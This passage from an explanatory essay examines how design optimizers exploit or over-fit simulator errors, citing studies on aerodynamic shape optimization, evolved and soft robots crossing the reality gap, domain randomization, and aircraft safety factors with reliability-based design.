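and that is the value the model uses. It isn't a property of air that anyone measured directly. The model's developers chose it so that the equation would reproduce the flow along a flat wall.

Other models have more equations. The k-ω SST model has one for the energy of the eddies and one for how fast that energy dissipates. Reynolds stress models calculate each stress separately, without the Boussinesq assumption, but they still need fitted formulas for other unknown terms.

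### Where the fit stops working

On most of a cruising wing, the air follows the surface much as it follows a flat wall, which helps explain why the Drag Prediction Workshops found good agreement there. Turbulence models are less reliable when the air separates from the surface. Zhang and colleagues simulated air flowing over a row of hills, a standard test case. The k-ω SST model made the separated region behind each hill much too long, which caused large errors throughout the flow. Their large-eddy simulation (LES) agreed well with measurements.

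The transition from smooth (laminar) to turbulent flow is another weak point. Halila, Martins and Fidkowski (2020) note that the Langtry–Menter transition model was developed for turbomachinery, where the incoming air is more turbulent than in free flight.

Shock waves also cause trouble. Air passing over a wing near the speed of sound can become supersonic and then slow down abruptly in a shock. The sudden rise in pressure thickens the boundary layer, the slow layer of air next to the surface, or makes it separate, which in turn moves the shock. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations of SBLI and Flow Control* (Munoz Lopez and Hergt, 2025) describes a shock between compressor blades in a DLR wind tunnel that oscillated mainly at around 500 times a second. A steady RANS calculation represents this motion as a single average flow. *The Current Gap Between Design Optimization and Experiments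 for Transonic Compressor Blades* (Munoz Lopez, Hergt and colleagues, 2023) reports that designers have to apply "undesirably high design-margins" in such conditions.

### Adjoint optimization, from airfoils to a whole wing

Early aerodynamic optimizers lacked the adjoint method and could handle only a few variables. Olivier Pironneau derived adjoint equations for simple flows in the 1970s, and *Aerodynamic design via control theory* (Jameson, 1988) extended the method to flows with shocks. Ten years later Jameson and colleagues used it to remove the shock from a simulated wing and fuselage at Mach 0.86.

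In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins recount this history and apply the method to a wing about the size of a Boeing 777's. The second solve works as it did for the bracket, except that K now describes how the flow equations respond to small changes around the current solution. Lyu and colleagues also differentiated the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model instead of holding the eddy viscosity fixed. This makes the gradient of the simulated score more accurate, but the gradient also includes any error in how the modelled turbulence responds to a change of shape.

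With 720 shape variables and the lift held constant at Mach 0.85, the optimizer cut the wing's drag from 199.7 counts to 182.8, or 8.5 per cent, mainly by eliminating the shock and spreading the lift more efficiently along the wing. Part of the gain was possible because the original designers had shaped the wing to work with a fuselage, which the benchmark removes, and had included some awkward features to make it more interesting for research. The benchmark also allowed the wing to become very thin near the tip, which would make a real wing heavier. When Lyu and colleagues required the wing to be at least as thick as the original everywhere, the drag rose by five counts.

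Their mesh study is an example of shared error. On the coarsest mesh, the simulated drag was 12.1 counts too high for the original wing and 14.5 too high for the optimized one, relative to values extrapolated to an infinitely fine mesh. Most of this error cancels when the two wings are compared, so the coarse mesh predicted a saving of 14.7 counts, compared with an extrapolated saving of 17.1.

An optimizer can still pursue gains too small for the simulator to resolve. Going from 192 shape variables to 720 lowered the drag by a further 0.6 counts. In DLR's workshop calculations, three turbulence models differed by almost five counts for one aircraft in mostly attached flow. Some of that difference would cancel in a comparison of two similar wings, but a reduction of 0.6 counts is still too small to rely on, while one of 17 counts is much safer.

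### Bumps at every sampled condition

The best-known failure in aerodynamic optimization can occur even without a faulty turbulence model. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started from the DAE-11, an airfoil (wing cross-section) he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. His solver combined equations for frictionless flow with separate ones for the boundary layer. He used an optimizer to minimize drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, and it found a 13 per cent reduction.

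As Drela added shape variables, however, the drag reduction held over a narrower and narrower range of lift. Laminar flow on this airfoil separates from the upper surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches, leaving a bubble of slow air underneath. The optimizer added a small bump that filled the bubble. At lower lift, the flow separated from the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher lift, the transition to turbulence moved rapidly ahead of the bump, which increased friction and led to an early stall.

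Optimizing for two lift coefficients produced an airfoil with two bumps, and optimizing for six produced six, although each did less harm between the sampled conditions. A simple calculation shows why extra conditions eventually help. Suppose an aircraft flies equally often at all lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5. A bump saves 10 counts of drag within 0.01 of one value and costs 1 count everywhere else. It helps over 4 per cent of the range, so it raises the average drag by

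0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.56 counts.

An optimizer that samples n well-spaced conditions, including the one at the bump, calculates an average change of

(n − 1 − 10)/n.

This is −10 counts with one condition and −0.83 with six, so the bump still looks worthwhile. With more than eleven conditions it doesn't.

Drela concluded that the number of sampled conditions should grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape variables. This takes a lot of computation because every condition needs its own simulation. A designer can instead use fewer variables or limit the curvature of the surface, but this may exclude good shapes.

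In a second example, Drela optimized an airfoil for flight near the speed of sound. The optimizer cut drag by 37 per cent at Mach 0.74 but increased it considerably at lower speeds. Optimizing across four Mach numbers gave a more useful airfoil, with faint bumps where the shock stood at each speed.

Lyu and colleagues encountered the same problem on the whole wing. Their optimizer gave the outer part a sharp leading edge, which works at exactly the right angle to the air but encourages the flow to separate at other angles. They then minimized the average drag over five conditions, varying the lift by 10 per cent and the Mach number by 0.01 in each direction. This made the edge blunter and improved performance away from the main condition, where drag rose by about two counts. Low-speed flight would need further conditions. Optimized transonic wings can also suffer from buffet, a shaking caused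 by unsteady separated flow. In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins therefore added a constraint based on how much of the simulated flow has separated.

Recent optimizers still find shapes that act on the shock. In *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026), simulated drag fell by as much as 34 per cent. The optimized surface slowed the air in two stages, an effect engineers sometimes produce by adding a bump. The benefit grew with Mach number and angle of attack. In the cases where the air slowed in two stages, the airfoil lost about 2 to 6 per cent of its lift.

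Drela, and separately Lyu and colleagues, found the faults by running the same simulator at other conditions. This test would not reveal an exploit of the turbulence model, because the simulator would repeat the error. Drela's bumps and the sharp leading edge are therefore better described as over-fitting to the operating condition. This is less certain for the bumps, which depend on details of transition that a simulator may predict badly even at the sampled conditions.

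### Exploits of frictionless flow

The Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, allow clearer exploits. Lyu and colleagues found that wings optimized with them tend to have a sharp rise in pressure near the trailing edge. Real flow would separate there, increasing the drag. The Euler equations leave out the boundary layer, so the optimization did not penalize the pressure rise.

*An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (Destarac, Carrier and colleagues, 2018) examines another benchmark. Six teams used the Euler equations to minimize the drag of a symmetric airfoil at Mach 0.85, and submitted seven shapes. Several solvers calculated about 40 counts of drag for one team's airfoil, but Destarac and colleagues initially calculated about 90 on their finer meshes.

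Both results were converged solutions for the same shape at the same speed. One had a single supersonic region on each side of the airfoil, and the other had two. The solver reached the first solution if it approached Mach 0.85 from a slightly higher speed, and the second if it approached from a slightly lower one. On the low-drag solution, reducing the Mach number by less than 0.001 made the drag jump. Another team's airfoil also had two solutions at the design speed, and a different solver showed similar behaviour, so a bug in one program can't explain it.

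The simulated score f̂(x) then depends on the history of the calculation as well as on the design, much as some contact forces depend on a solver's starting guess. If an optimizer happens to reach the low-drag solution, it will keep the shape, even though a small change in speed could more than double its drag.

The optimized airfoils were also harder to simulate accurately than the original. Between the coarsest and finest meshes, the original airfoil's drag changed by 2 counts, while the drag of the optimized ones fell by 12 to 40. A mesh study on the original airfoil would therefore have badly underestimated the error for the optimized ones. The coarse mesh overestimated the optimized airfoils' drag, so in this case the optimizer wasn't benefiting from the discretization error.

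### Checking shapes with other turbulence models

Simulating an optimized design again with a second turbulence model tests for exploits and takes little computation. *Topology optimization of two-fluid turbulent heat exchangers* (2026) did this. Two simpler models gave pressure drops and temperature changes within 3 per cent of those from a Reynolds stress model, and the conclusions about the design's advantages stayed the same. The comparison covered only one optimized design at one flow condition, and all three models describe only the average flow.

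LES is a stronger test, and it exposed a serious failure of the standard RANS model in the flow over hills. Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the hills to optimize a score that combined drag with the energy of the eddies, and RANS predicted the wrong trend. When they used RANS to guide a search with LES, the search still needed more than ten LES runs, no fewer than without RANS. They then corrected the turbulence model to match LES for one hill shape and updated it during the search. This time they found the best width with two LES runs and used a third to check it. The method has not yet been shown to work on complicated shapes, since this problem had only one design variable.

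Researchers can also optimize with LES directly. *Shape optimization for trailing-edge noise reduction using large-eddy simulation and ensemble-based method* (2025) redesigned the rear edge of an airfoil, lowering its simulated drag by 5.6 per cent and raising its lift by 32.9 per cent while reducing noise. LES computes the large eddies and models only the small ones, so the optimizer has less opportunity to exploit a turbulence model.

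Talnikar and Wang (2020) explain in *Adjoint-based trailing edge shape optimization of a transonic turbine vane* that adjoint gradients are a problem with this approach. Turbulence is chaotic, so a tiny change in shape soon alters every eddy, even if the average drag barely changes. If a disturbance doubles every tenth of a second, it grows about a billionfold in three seconds, and an ordinary adjoint calculation over that time can inflate the gradient just as much. Talnikar and Wang used a search method that tolerates noisy scores and gradients. They described the shape as a mixture of only five designs, but the optimization still required a supercomputer.

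### Optimizing for several turbulence models at once

A designer can also include disagreement between turbulence models in the objective. *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (2021) selects among fundamentally different RANS models at random, with equal probability, while optimizing an airfoil, so over many steps the optimizer improves the average result across the models. If there were three models and one wrongly predicted a saving of 9 counts for a shape, that error would add only 3 counts to the average saving. Errors that all the models share would remain, such as the excess lift that the workshop programs predicted near the rear of the wing.

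Another method changes the Reynolds stresses within one turbulence model. The stresses have an overall strength, a shape (how strongly the eddies move in each direction) and an orientation. Physics limits the shape to a range between three extremes, in which the eddies move along one direction, equally in two, or equally in all three. The engineer simulates each of the first two extremes twice, once with the orientation that creates the most turbulence and once with the one that creates the least. Orientation makes no difference to the third extreme, so it needs only one simulation. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) describes these five simulations, which are run in addition to the original one. With five flight conditions, each candidate wing would need 30 simulations instead of five.

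If a design still outperforms the alternatives in all the extra simulations, its advantage is less likely to come from the turbulence model. But the range of results is not a proven bound like the one for compliance. *Physically constrained eigenspace perturbation for turbulence model uncertainty estimation* (2023) shows that the usual way of changing the orientation can produce physically impossible stresses.

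### Optimized shapes in wind and water tunnels

One of the best-documented recent tests used compressor blades from DLR. Munoz Lopez and colleagues used RANS to minimize the blades' losses at the main operating point and over a range of air angles. They chose a design that also performed well under other conditions, modified it slightly for manufacture and for the wind tunnel, and built six blades. The measured losses were within 3 to 6 per cent of the predictions across the working range. The predictions were less accurate near the ends of that range, including the point where the passages between the blades choke and can't carry any more air.

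This is good evidence that the optimizer hadn't found a large error in the turbulence model. It is weaker evidence of an improvement, because the reported results compare the new blades with their own simulation, not with older blades in the same tunnel. If the simulator's errors on two designs were independent, an error of a few per cent on each could hide a gain of similar size.

*Aerodynamic Design and Experimental Characterization of an Airfoil at Low Reynolds Numbers* compares its airfoil with Drela's DAE-11, using a water tunnel and simulations, and reports about 60 per cent less drag at the same lift. The Reynolds number, which rises with the size and speed of a wing, was 50,000. The DAE-11 was designed for human-powered aircraft, and one with a wing one metre from front to back, flying at 6 metres per second, operates at about 400,000, so the DAE-11 was probably tested far outside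 its design conditions. The three-dimensional simulations also consistently predicted too little drag at positive angles of attack, which makes a design look better than it is.

Solvers can also underestimate an improvement. Botez, Koreanschi and Sugar-Gabor (2016), in *Numerical and experimental validation of a morphed wing geometry*, optimized a shape-changing wing to keep the flow on its upper surface laminar for longer. The improvement in the wind tunnel was larger than their solver had predicted.

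None of these optimizers appears to have gained much from exploiting a RANS turbulence model. Reducing drag at cruise mostly means weakening shocks and keeping the flow attached, so the search tends to move towards flows that the models predict well. Over-fitting to the operating condition is a more common and better-documented failure. The risk of exploiting the turbulence model is higher for shapes whose benefit depends on separated flow or on exactly where transition occurs, since the standard model could not predict even the trend for Zhang and colleagues' hills.

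Too few published tests exist to say more than that. Munoz Lopez and colleagues write that opportunities to test a new compressor blade design are still rare, and perhaps rarer now than in the past. Drela, Lyu and colleagues, and Destarac and colleagues all judged their optimized shapes by simulation. Aircraft manufacturers presumably have many more measurements but have commercial reasons to keep them private. They also still need wind tunnels. Wahls, who helped organize the first drag workshops, says in Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools* that computations are "not mature enough" to replace them.

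## Robots optimized in contact simulators, then built

Robots have transferred to reality less consistently than DLR's compressor blades. One of the earliest experiments with physically built, simulator-optimized designs produced one nearly perfect prediction and two poor ones.

### Three printed crawlers

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) started with 200 empty designs. For 300 to 600 generations, an evolutionary algorithm added, altered and removed bars, motors and artificial neurons. They scored each robot by how far it moved in 12 cycles of its controller. Their simulator treated the robot as balanced at every instant, so no design could depend on momentum. They then 3D-printed three of the winners, joints included, and only had to snap in the motors by hand.

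| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance (cm) | Measured as share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

The measured distances include a correction for the printed robots' smaller size. A designer who trusted the simulator would choose the pusher, but in reality the pusher travelled 15 centimetres (39 per cent) less than the tetrahedron, which went furthest.

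Lipson and Pollack blame the losses on slipping limbs, which means the simulated friction was unrealistic. All three robots still moved by the mechanism that had evolved in simulation, so they weren't pure exploits like Cheney's vibrating robots. The pusher's ratcheting motion also occurred in the physical robot, but most of its simulated score came from friction that the real floor didn't provide.

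### Mapping the reality gap

Roboticists call the difference between a robot's simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor followed a sine wave, and two parameters set all the waves. The best gaits from ten runs of evolution in the Bullet physics engine covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres. Given that spread, at least one of the ten must have covered more than 800 millimetres, so some gaits transferred much better than others.

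Because only two numbers varied, the team could map the whole design space with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. In one corner of the design space, gaits that were fast in simulation barely worked on the robot. The best real gaits covered about 1,500 millimetres, and optimizing in simulation alone lost nearly three-quarters of that distance.

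Mouret and colleagues attribute the differences between simulation and reality to a contact model that couldn't reproduce slipping accurately and to fast gaits that keep the robot off balance, which magnify small errors. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, about as good as hand-tuned gaits. The engine was accurate for those gaits, but nothing in the optimization favoured them.

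### Learning where the simulator is right

The transferability approach has the search maximize both the distance the robot travels in simulation and a prediction of how closely the real robot would follow the simulated motion.

The program used a few hardware trials to predict how accurately the simulator modelled each gait. After each trial, it compared the robot's real path with its simulated path. It then estimated the mismatch for untested gaits from three features of their simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. Every 20 generations, the team tested the gait that differed most from the rest of the population. At the end, they chose the fastest gait whose predicted accuracy was above a set level.

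About ten hardware trials were enough to find good gaits that worked on the real robot. From so few trials, a program can learn a crude rule, such as treating any gait in which the body rises unusually high as unlikely to transfer, but not the physics of walking. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated and real performance differed by less than 10 per cent for good gaits found this way, compared with more than 100 per cent for the gaits that scored best in simulation alone.

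The gaits also worked better on the robot than those from any alternative tested, including evolution directly on the hardware with 20 trials. They weren't the best possible gaits, though. The method avoids gaits that the simulator models inaccurately, and one of those may work extremely well on the real robot.

A related method uses the simulator only to produce a varied list of candidates. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe a search that generated thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot, using a simulation of the intact machine. After the team damaged the real robot, a second program chose which gaits to try on it and found a good one within about a dozen trials for every kind of damage tested. The simulation didn't include the damage, but some of the gaits it had scored didn't depend on the damaged part.

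### Making false features unreliable

Another approach is to change the simulator so that exploiting its errors no longer improves a controller's score. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) divides a simulation into features that have a counterpart in reality and features that exist only because the program needs some value for them. The designer varies the real features slightly from trial to trial, and the artificial ones so much that no controller can use them. A controller that scores well in every trial must therefore rely on the real features and tolerate some error in them.

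The variation has to occur between trials. Jakobi recounts an earlier experiment, published in Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's *Noise and The Reality Gap*, in which the simulator added more noise than a real wheeled robot experiences. Because the noise was always present, controllers evolved to use it and then failed on the robot. A controller might, for example, rely on random jitter to get out of a corner.

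Jakobi tested the method on a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. The robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a lamp was on, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. In place of a T-junction, the simulator moved the robot from one endless corridor into the middle of another, and randomly changed what the sensors detected where the opening behind the robot should have been. The program was about 300 lines long and simulated 17 months of driving in four hours.

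The real robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. If its true success rate were below 95 per cent, it would get all 60 right less than one time in twenty. Twenty of the trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. But a small robot on wheels avoids most of the difficulties of contact, and Jakobi's program didn't calculate contact forces.

Legged robots are a harder case. *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a simulator that Jakobi wrote for a robot with eight legs and 16 motors, which was accurate only for good walking. It calculated the speed of each side of the body by adding up the movements of the legs, giving more weight to legs nearer the ground. This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air doesn't push the body. But the fastest gait under this rule keeps the pushing legs low and lifts the returning legs high, which is also how a real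 robot should walk. The score included penalties for losing balance and for dragging the belly.

Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot, though sometimes more jerkily or quickly than in simulation. The robot had no sensors to record its leg movements, so there are no measurements to compare with the simulation. Jakobi didn't need to randomize anything. The simulator was very inaccurate when legs clashed or bodies dragged, but these errors didn't make bad gaits rank highest, so they caused no regret.

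### Domain randomization

Modern robot training applies Jakobi's idea directly to the parameters of a physics engine, under the name domain randomization. An engineer first chooses which quantities to vary, such as masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise, and a range for each. At the start of every simulated attempt, the program draws a new set of values. The controller acts without being told them, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise its average score over all the draws. In symbols, training maximizes

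J(θ) = average over ξ of J(θ, ξ),

where θ stands for the controller's settings and ξ for one set of physical values.

Suppose gait A covers 10 metres if the friction coefficient is between 0.48 and 0.52, and otherwise falls after 1 metre. Gait B covers 6 metres at any friction from 0.3 to 0.9. In a simulator with friction fixed at 0.5, A wins easily. If friction varies evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, A succeeds in one attempt out of 15 and averages

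(1/15) × 10 + (14/15) × 1 = 1.6 metres,

so training favours B. A controller can't gain much from a feature that is present in only a few of the draws.

Using more sets of values also makes the simulated score less optimistic. A controller's average score over n + 1 sets equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out one set at a time. No controller can beat the best controller for each of those smaller groups, so the expected best score never rises as the number of sets increases. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes this as a decline in simulation optimization bias, the effect that makes the best of twenty equal brackets look better than it is.

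That result assumes that reality is one more draw from the same distribution, but a real floor isn't. A gait C might score 9 metres because the engine pushes its sinking feet out of the floor too hard. If the engine does this at every value of friction and mass, C still averages 9 metres and beats B. Randomizing parameters removes the reward for exploiting one set of values, but a design can still gain by exploiting an equation that every version shares. Trying the controller in a second engine can expose some of these faults. Muratore and colleagues mention notable differences when moving controllers between the Vortex and Bullet engines.

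The engineer also has to decide when to vary the values. Changing the sizes of stacked cubes mid-attempt would make them overlap or lose contact, and the simulator would produce movement with no physical cause. Most projects therefore draw new values once per attempt, although Muratore and colleagues note that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. Some also apply random pushes at every time step. If the ranges are too wide, training may fail to find any controller that copes with all the values.

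By 2020, researchers had used the method to train a four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to turn objects in its fingers. Muratore and colleagues report that most papers on walking stress varying the terrain and the contact model, the parts of the simulation that engineers trust least.

### Soft crawlers

*Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (Schaff, Sedal and Walter, 2022) provides an unusually direct comparison of elasticity and friction because its simulator modeled both. The simulator used finite elements to model the rubber legs as linear elastic, and Coulomb's law to model friction with the floor. Each robot was a disk with three to six inflatable legs, and each leg was connected to one of three air supplies, which gives 6,972 designs. Schaff, Sedal and Walter used reinforcement learning to train one controller for all the designs while the search gradually concentrated on the best.

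The team built the top five designs and a four-legged robot based on an expert's design, then let each crawl for 20 seconds. Four of the five beat the expert's robot, and the best went 2.3 times as far. Two came within about a centimetre of their simulated distance, allowing for variation between trials, but the other three fell well short of theirs.

Schaff and colleagues needed to correct the elastic part of their model, and did so with a simple measurement on one real leg. They inflated the leg to known pressures, found the pressures that bent the simulated leg equally far, and fitted a straight-line conversion between the two. They say this greatly improved transfer.

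Friction was harder to correct. The largest remaining errors came from stick-slip, in which a foot grips until the force on it passes a limit and then suddenly slides. In the three robots that fell short, the front legs were meant to hold the body in place while the back legs inflated. They gripped well in simulation but slid backwards on the real floor at every step. The best design tilted onto its side, which reduced the front leg's contact with the floor and let that leg slip forward. This robot slid back only 0.7 centimetres per step, compared with 1.2 for the expert's robot.

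The expert's robot crawled further in reality than in simulation, despite detailed tuning of the simulator. The simulator's errors therefore exaggerated the optimized robots' advantage over the expert's robot, but four of them had a large enough advantage to outperform it in reality too.

In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used gradients instead of trial and error. Their program started with a block of soft material containing randomly placed holes and muscles, and changed the body after each simulation. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the design had legs and moved at half a body length per second. The team cast the design in silicone, and the resulting robot travelled significantly further than an unoptimized one.

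That comparison shows that the simulator ranked the two designs correctly, but the unoptimized robot was a much weaker baseline than an expert's design would have been. Matthews and colleagues also coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to make the real friction match the simulated value, a method that helps in a laboratory but not on a factory floor.

### Which precautions mattered

None of these projects removed its precautions one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each precaution contributed. Comparing the projects still rules out some simple explanations.

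Lipson and Pollack's crawlers, Mouret's quadruped and the soft robots all moved without sensing their surroundings, and some of them transferred well, so feedback isn't essential. But it does make large errors tolerable. Jakobi's simulator added random offsets of up to 1 centimetre per second to the wheel speeds. If one wheel ran that much faster than the other, a robot without sensors would turn about 11 degrees per second and soon hit a wall. The real robot could detect the walls and steer away.

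Randomization wasn't essential either, since the eight-legged robot walked without it. Penalties on bad motion may explain its success instead, although the controllers still worked on the robot when a bug in an early version of Jakobi's program applied the balance penalty more or less at random. That version still penalized dragging the belly and favoured lifting the returning legs.

A better engine helps if it removes a fault that affects the task, as the changed PhysX threshold did for cans placed in baskets. Switching engines without a specific fault to fix has been less useful. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried ODE, Bullet and DART over several years and found no notable gain in accuracy. They would prefer engines that also estimate how reliable each prediction is, for example by rerunning a gait with different friction values and measuring how much the results vary. This test would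 flag gait A in the earlier example but not gait C.

The methods that worked either kept the search among behaviours that the simulator predicts well or kept other behaviours from scoring well. These results partly support the claim that contact simulators invite exploits. Without such precautions, Mouret's quadruped covered only a third of its simulated distance in reality. But the errors were concentrated in certain gaits, and a search that avoided those gaits could use the same simulator successfully.

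A crude model of air can mislead a search at least as badly as Bullet's model of contact did. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) built 13 evolved wings and measured their lift on a flapping rig, where they touched only air. The wing with the highest simulated lift, 13.9 grams, produced 4.4 grams, while the wing with the lowest, 2.9 grams, produced 10.1 grams, the most of any wing tested. The search optimized for low power use as well as lift. The simulator calculated air forces with a simplified formula that ignored how a wing interacts with its own wake.

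### Hands

Walking tolerates a good deal of error. Jakobi counts a controller as transferred if the real robot performs the task, even if it moves differently from the simulated one, so a robot that walks a little jerkily still passes. That standard would be too loose for a demultiplexer. Manipulation with fingers often tolerates less error than walking, because a small error in one contact can make the robot drop the object.

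Even so, simulators are a standard way to train robotic hands. In Abuelsamen's 2026 survey, 54 of 113 methods use reinforcement learning in a simulator. The controller trained there receives information that a real robot can't sense, such as exact friction and the object's velocity. In about half of these projects, a second controller then learns to imitate it using only cameras and joint sensors, and this second controller runs on the hardware.

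The field is moving towards training on human demonstrations, which accounted for 22 of the 34 methods from 2025 and 8 of the first 13 from 2026. Demonstrations avoid the need to simulate contact during training, but they also spare researchers the work of designing a reward, so the shift doesn't prove that simulators failed.

The published success rates aren't enough to determine how well the simulated policies transfer. Only 70 of the 113 papers report how many trials a rate is based on. If a hand succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. No two papers define success the same way, either. One requires the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. At 1 millimetre per second, the slipping speed estimated earlier for a softened contact, an object would slide 2 centimetres in the longer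 test and half a millimetre in the shorter one.

Another risk is that a simulated fingertip sinks into an object and holds it in a way that no real finger could. Abuelsamen found that papers reporting the depth of this overlap measure it on a planned grasp or a reference motion, not on the motion that the trained controller produces. One project on two-handed grasping rejected any grasp with more than 1.5 millimetres of total overlap, and still named overlap as the main cause of failed grasps. Recording the depth throughout every simulated attempt would let researchers find controllers that depend on overlap before trying them on a real hand.

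## Safety factors and design under uncertainty

Overestimating the distance a robot can crawl by a factor of three does no harm, but the same error in a wing's strength would kill people. Aircraft engineers therefore require a wing's calculated strength to exceed what they expect it to need. The safety factor is a structure's calculated strength divided by the load it has to carry.

### The factor of 1.5

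For airliners, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* rule sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Engineers multiply the limit load by this factor to get the ultimate load. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, the equivalent European rule, defines the limit load as the maximum load expected in service. If a wing's limit load is 100 tonnes, the wing has to hold 150 tonnes.

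This single number has to cover loads above the forecast, metal below its specified strength and errors in the simulator. Consider the simulator first. Let R(x) be the true strength of design x, R̂(x) its simulated strength and S the load, and suppose engineers accept a design if R̂(x) is at least kS. If the simulator never overrates strength by more than a factor of k, then

R(x) ≥ R̂(x)/k ≥ S,

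and every accepted design holds. Like the bound on regret, this needs an error limit that applies to every design the optimizer can reach. But the limit can be loose, and it matters only in one direction. The factor prevents collapse, not regret, so the optimizer may still choose a safe design that is heavier than necessary.

Variation in materials and loads uses up part of the safety factor, which leaves less to cover simulator error. Suppose a part has a simulated strength of 150 and a forecast load of 100. If the simulator overrates strength by 20 per cent, the true strength is 125. Metal that is 10 per cent too weak reduces it to 112.5, which is just enough for a load of 110, 10 per cent above the forecast. If the simulator overrates strength by 30 per cent, the part breaks with the same metal and load.

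Parts designed by hand often have extra strength that nobody calculated, because the designer rounded a thickness up or left out of the model a detail that adds strength. An optimizer that minimizes weight removes material until the simulated strength is exactly kS, so it tends to eliminate this extra strength.

A weight-saving programme had a similar effect on the wing of the Airbus A380. In 2006 Airbus bent a full-size wing towards its ultimate load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wing had already held the limit load. FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* says it broke between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, after bending by 7.4 metres. Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said the simulations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" and that a result within 3 per cent of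 the target demonstrated their accuracy.

If the simulations predicted failure at exactly 1.5, they overestimated the wing's strength by at most 3.4 per cent, which is excellent for such a complex structure. However, FlightGlobal reports that Airbus engineers had earlier planned to measure the wing's remaining margin after the ultimate-load test, which suggests that they expected it to survive. A wing with a hidden reserve of 10 per cent would have passed the test, and the same simulation error would have gone unnoticed.

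Passing a load test gives less information about the simulator than failing one. *A400M wing passes critical test* (Airbus Defence & Space, 2010) reports that the wing of the A400M, a military transport aircraft, held 150 per cent of its limit load in 2010. This shows the wing was strong enough, but only a test to destruction can show how far the prediction was from the real strength.

### The same factor can give very different safety

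Suppose the strength R and the load S of a part both follow bell curves, with averages of 150 and 100. The safety factor is 1.5. The part fails when R is less than S. The difference R − S also follows a bell curve, so the probability of failure is

P(R < S) = Φ(−β), where β = (150 − 100)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²).

Here σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of strength and load, and Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. If each standard deviation is 10 per cent of its average, they are 15 and 10. Then β is 50/18.0 = 2.77, and about 0.3 per cent of parts fail. If each is 5 per cent, β is 5.55 and one part in 70 million fails.

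The second figure depends on everything else being right. The table shows what happens if the simulator overestimates the average strength by 20 per cent, or if one part in 10,000 has a crack that halves its strength.

| Case, always with a calculated factor of 1.5 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations of 10% | 1 in 360 |
| Standard deviations of 5% | 1 in 70 million |
| 5%, but the simulator overrates strength by 20% | 1 in 1,100 |
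| 5%, but one part in 10,000 is cracked | 1 in 10,000 |

Nobody can confirm a figure like one in 70 million by breaking parts, because it depends on the far tails of the two bell curves. A rare defect or a modest simulator error can easily matter more than the variation the engineer measured.

### Putting uncertainty into the objective

Instead of adding a margin afterwards, an engineer can include the uncertainty in the optimization. Let ξ stand for everything uncertain, such as the load's direction and the metal's stiffness, and let c(x, ξ) be a cost to minimize, such as the sag of a bracket. Robust design optimization usually takes one of two forms. The first minimizes a combination of the mean and the spread,

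mean of c(x, ξ) + k × standard deviation of c(x, ξ),

where k now expresses how much the engineer dislikes variation. Suppose bracket A sags by 10 millimetres on average with a standard deviation of 4, and bracket B by 12 with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 0 the optimizer prefers A. With k = 2 the scores are 18 and 14, and it prefers B.

The second form uses a set U of possible conditions and minimizes the worst result in it:

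minimize over x the largest c(x, ξ) for ξ in U.

Photonic designers use a small uncertainty set when they optimize over-etched and under-etched versions of a device together. Domain randomization in robotics instead minimizes an average loss.

Reliability-based design limits the probability of failure instead. If w(x) is the weight of the part, the problem is to

minimize w(x) subject to P[R(x, ξ) < S(ξ)] ≤ p.

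This can save a lot of material. In the example above, a failure probability of 0.3 per cent requires an average strength of 150 if the standard deviations are 10 per cent, but only 122 if they are 5 per cent. A reliability-based optimizer given the 5 per cent figure will cut the safety factor to 1.22. If the true figure is 10 per cent, about one part in 12 will fail. The fixed factor of 1.5 wastes material when variation is small, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of that variation.

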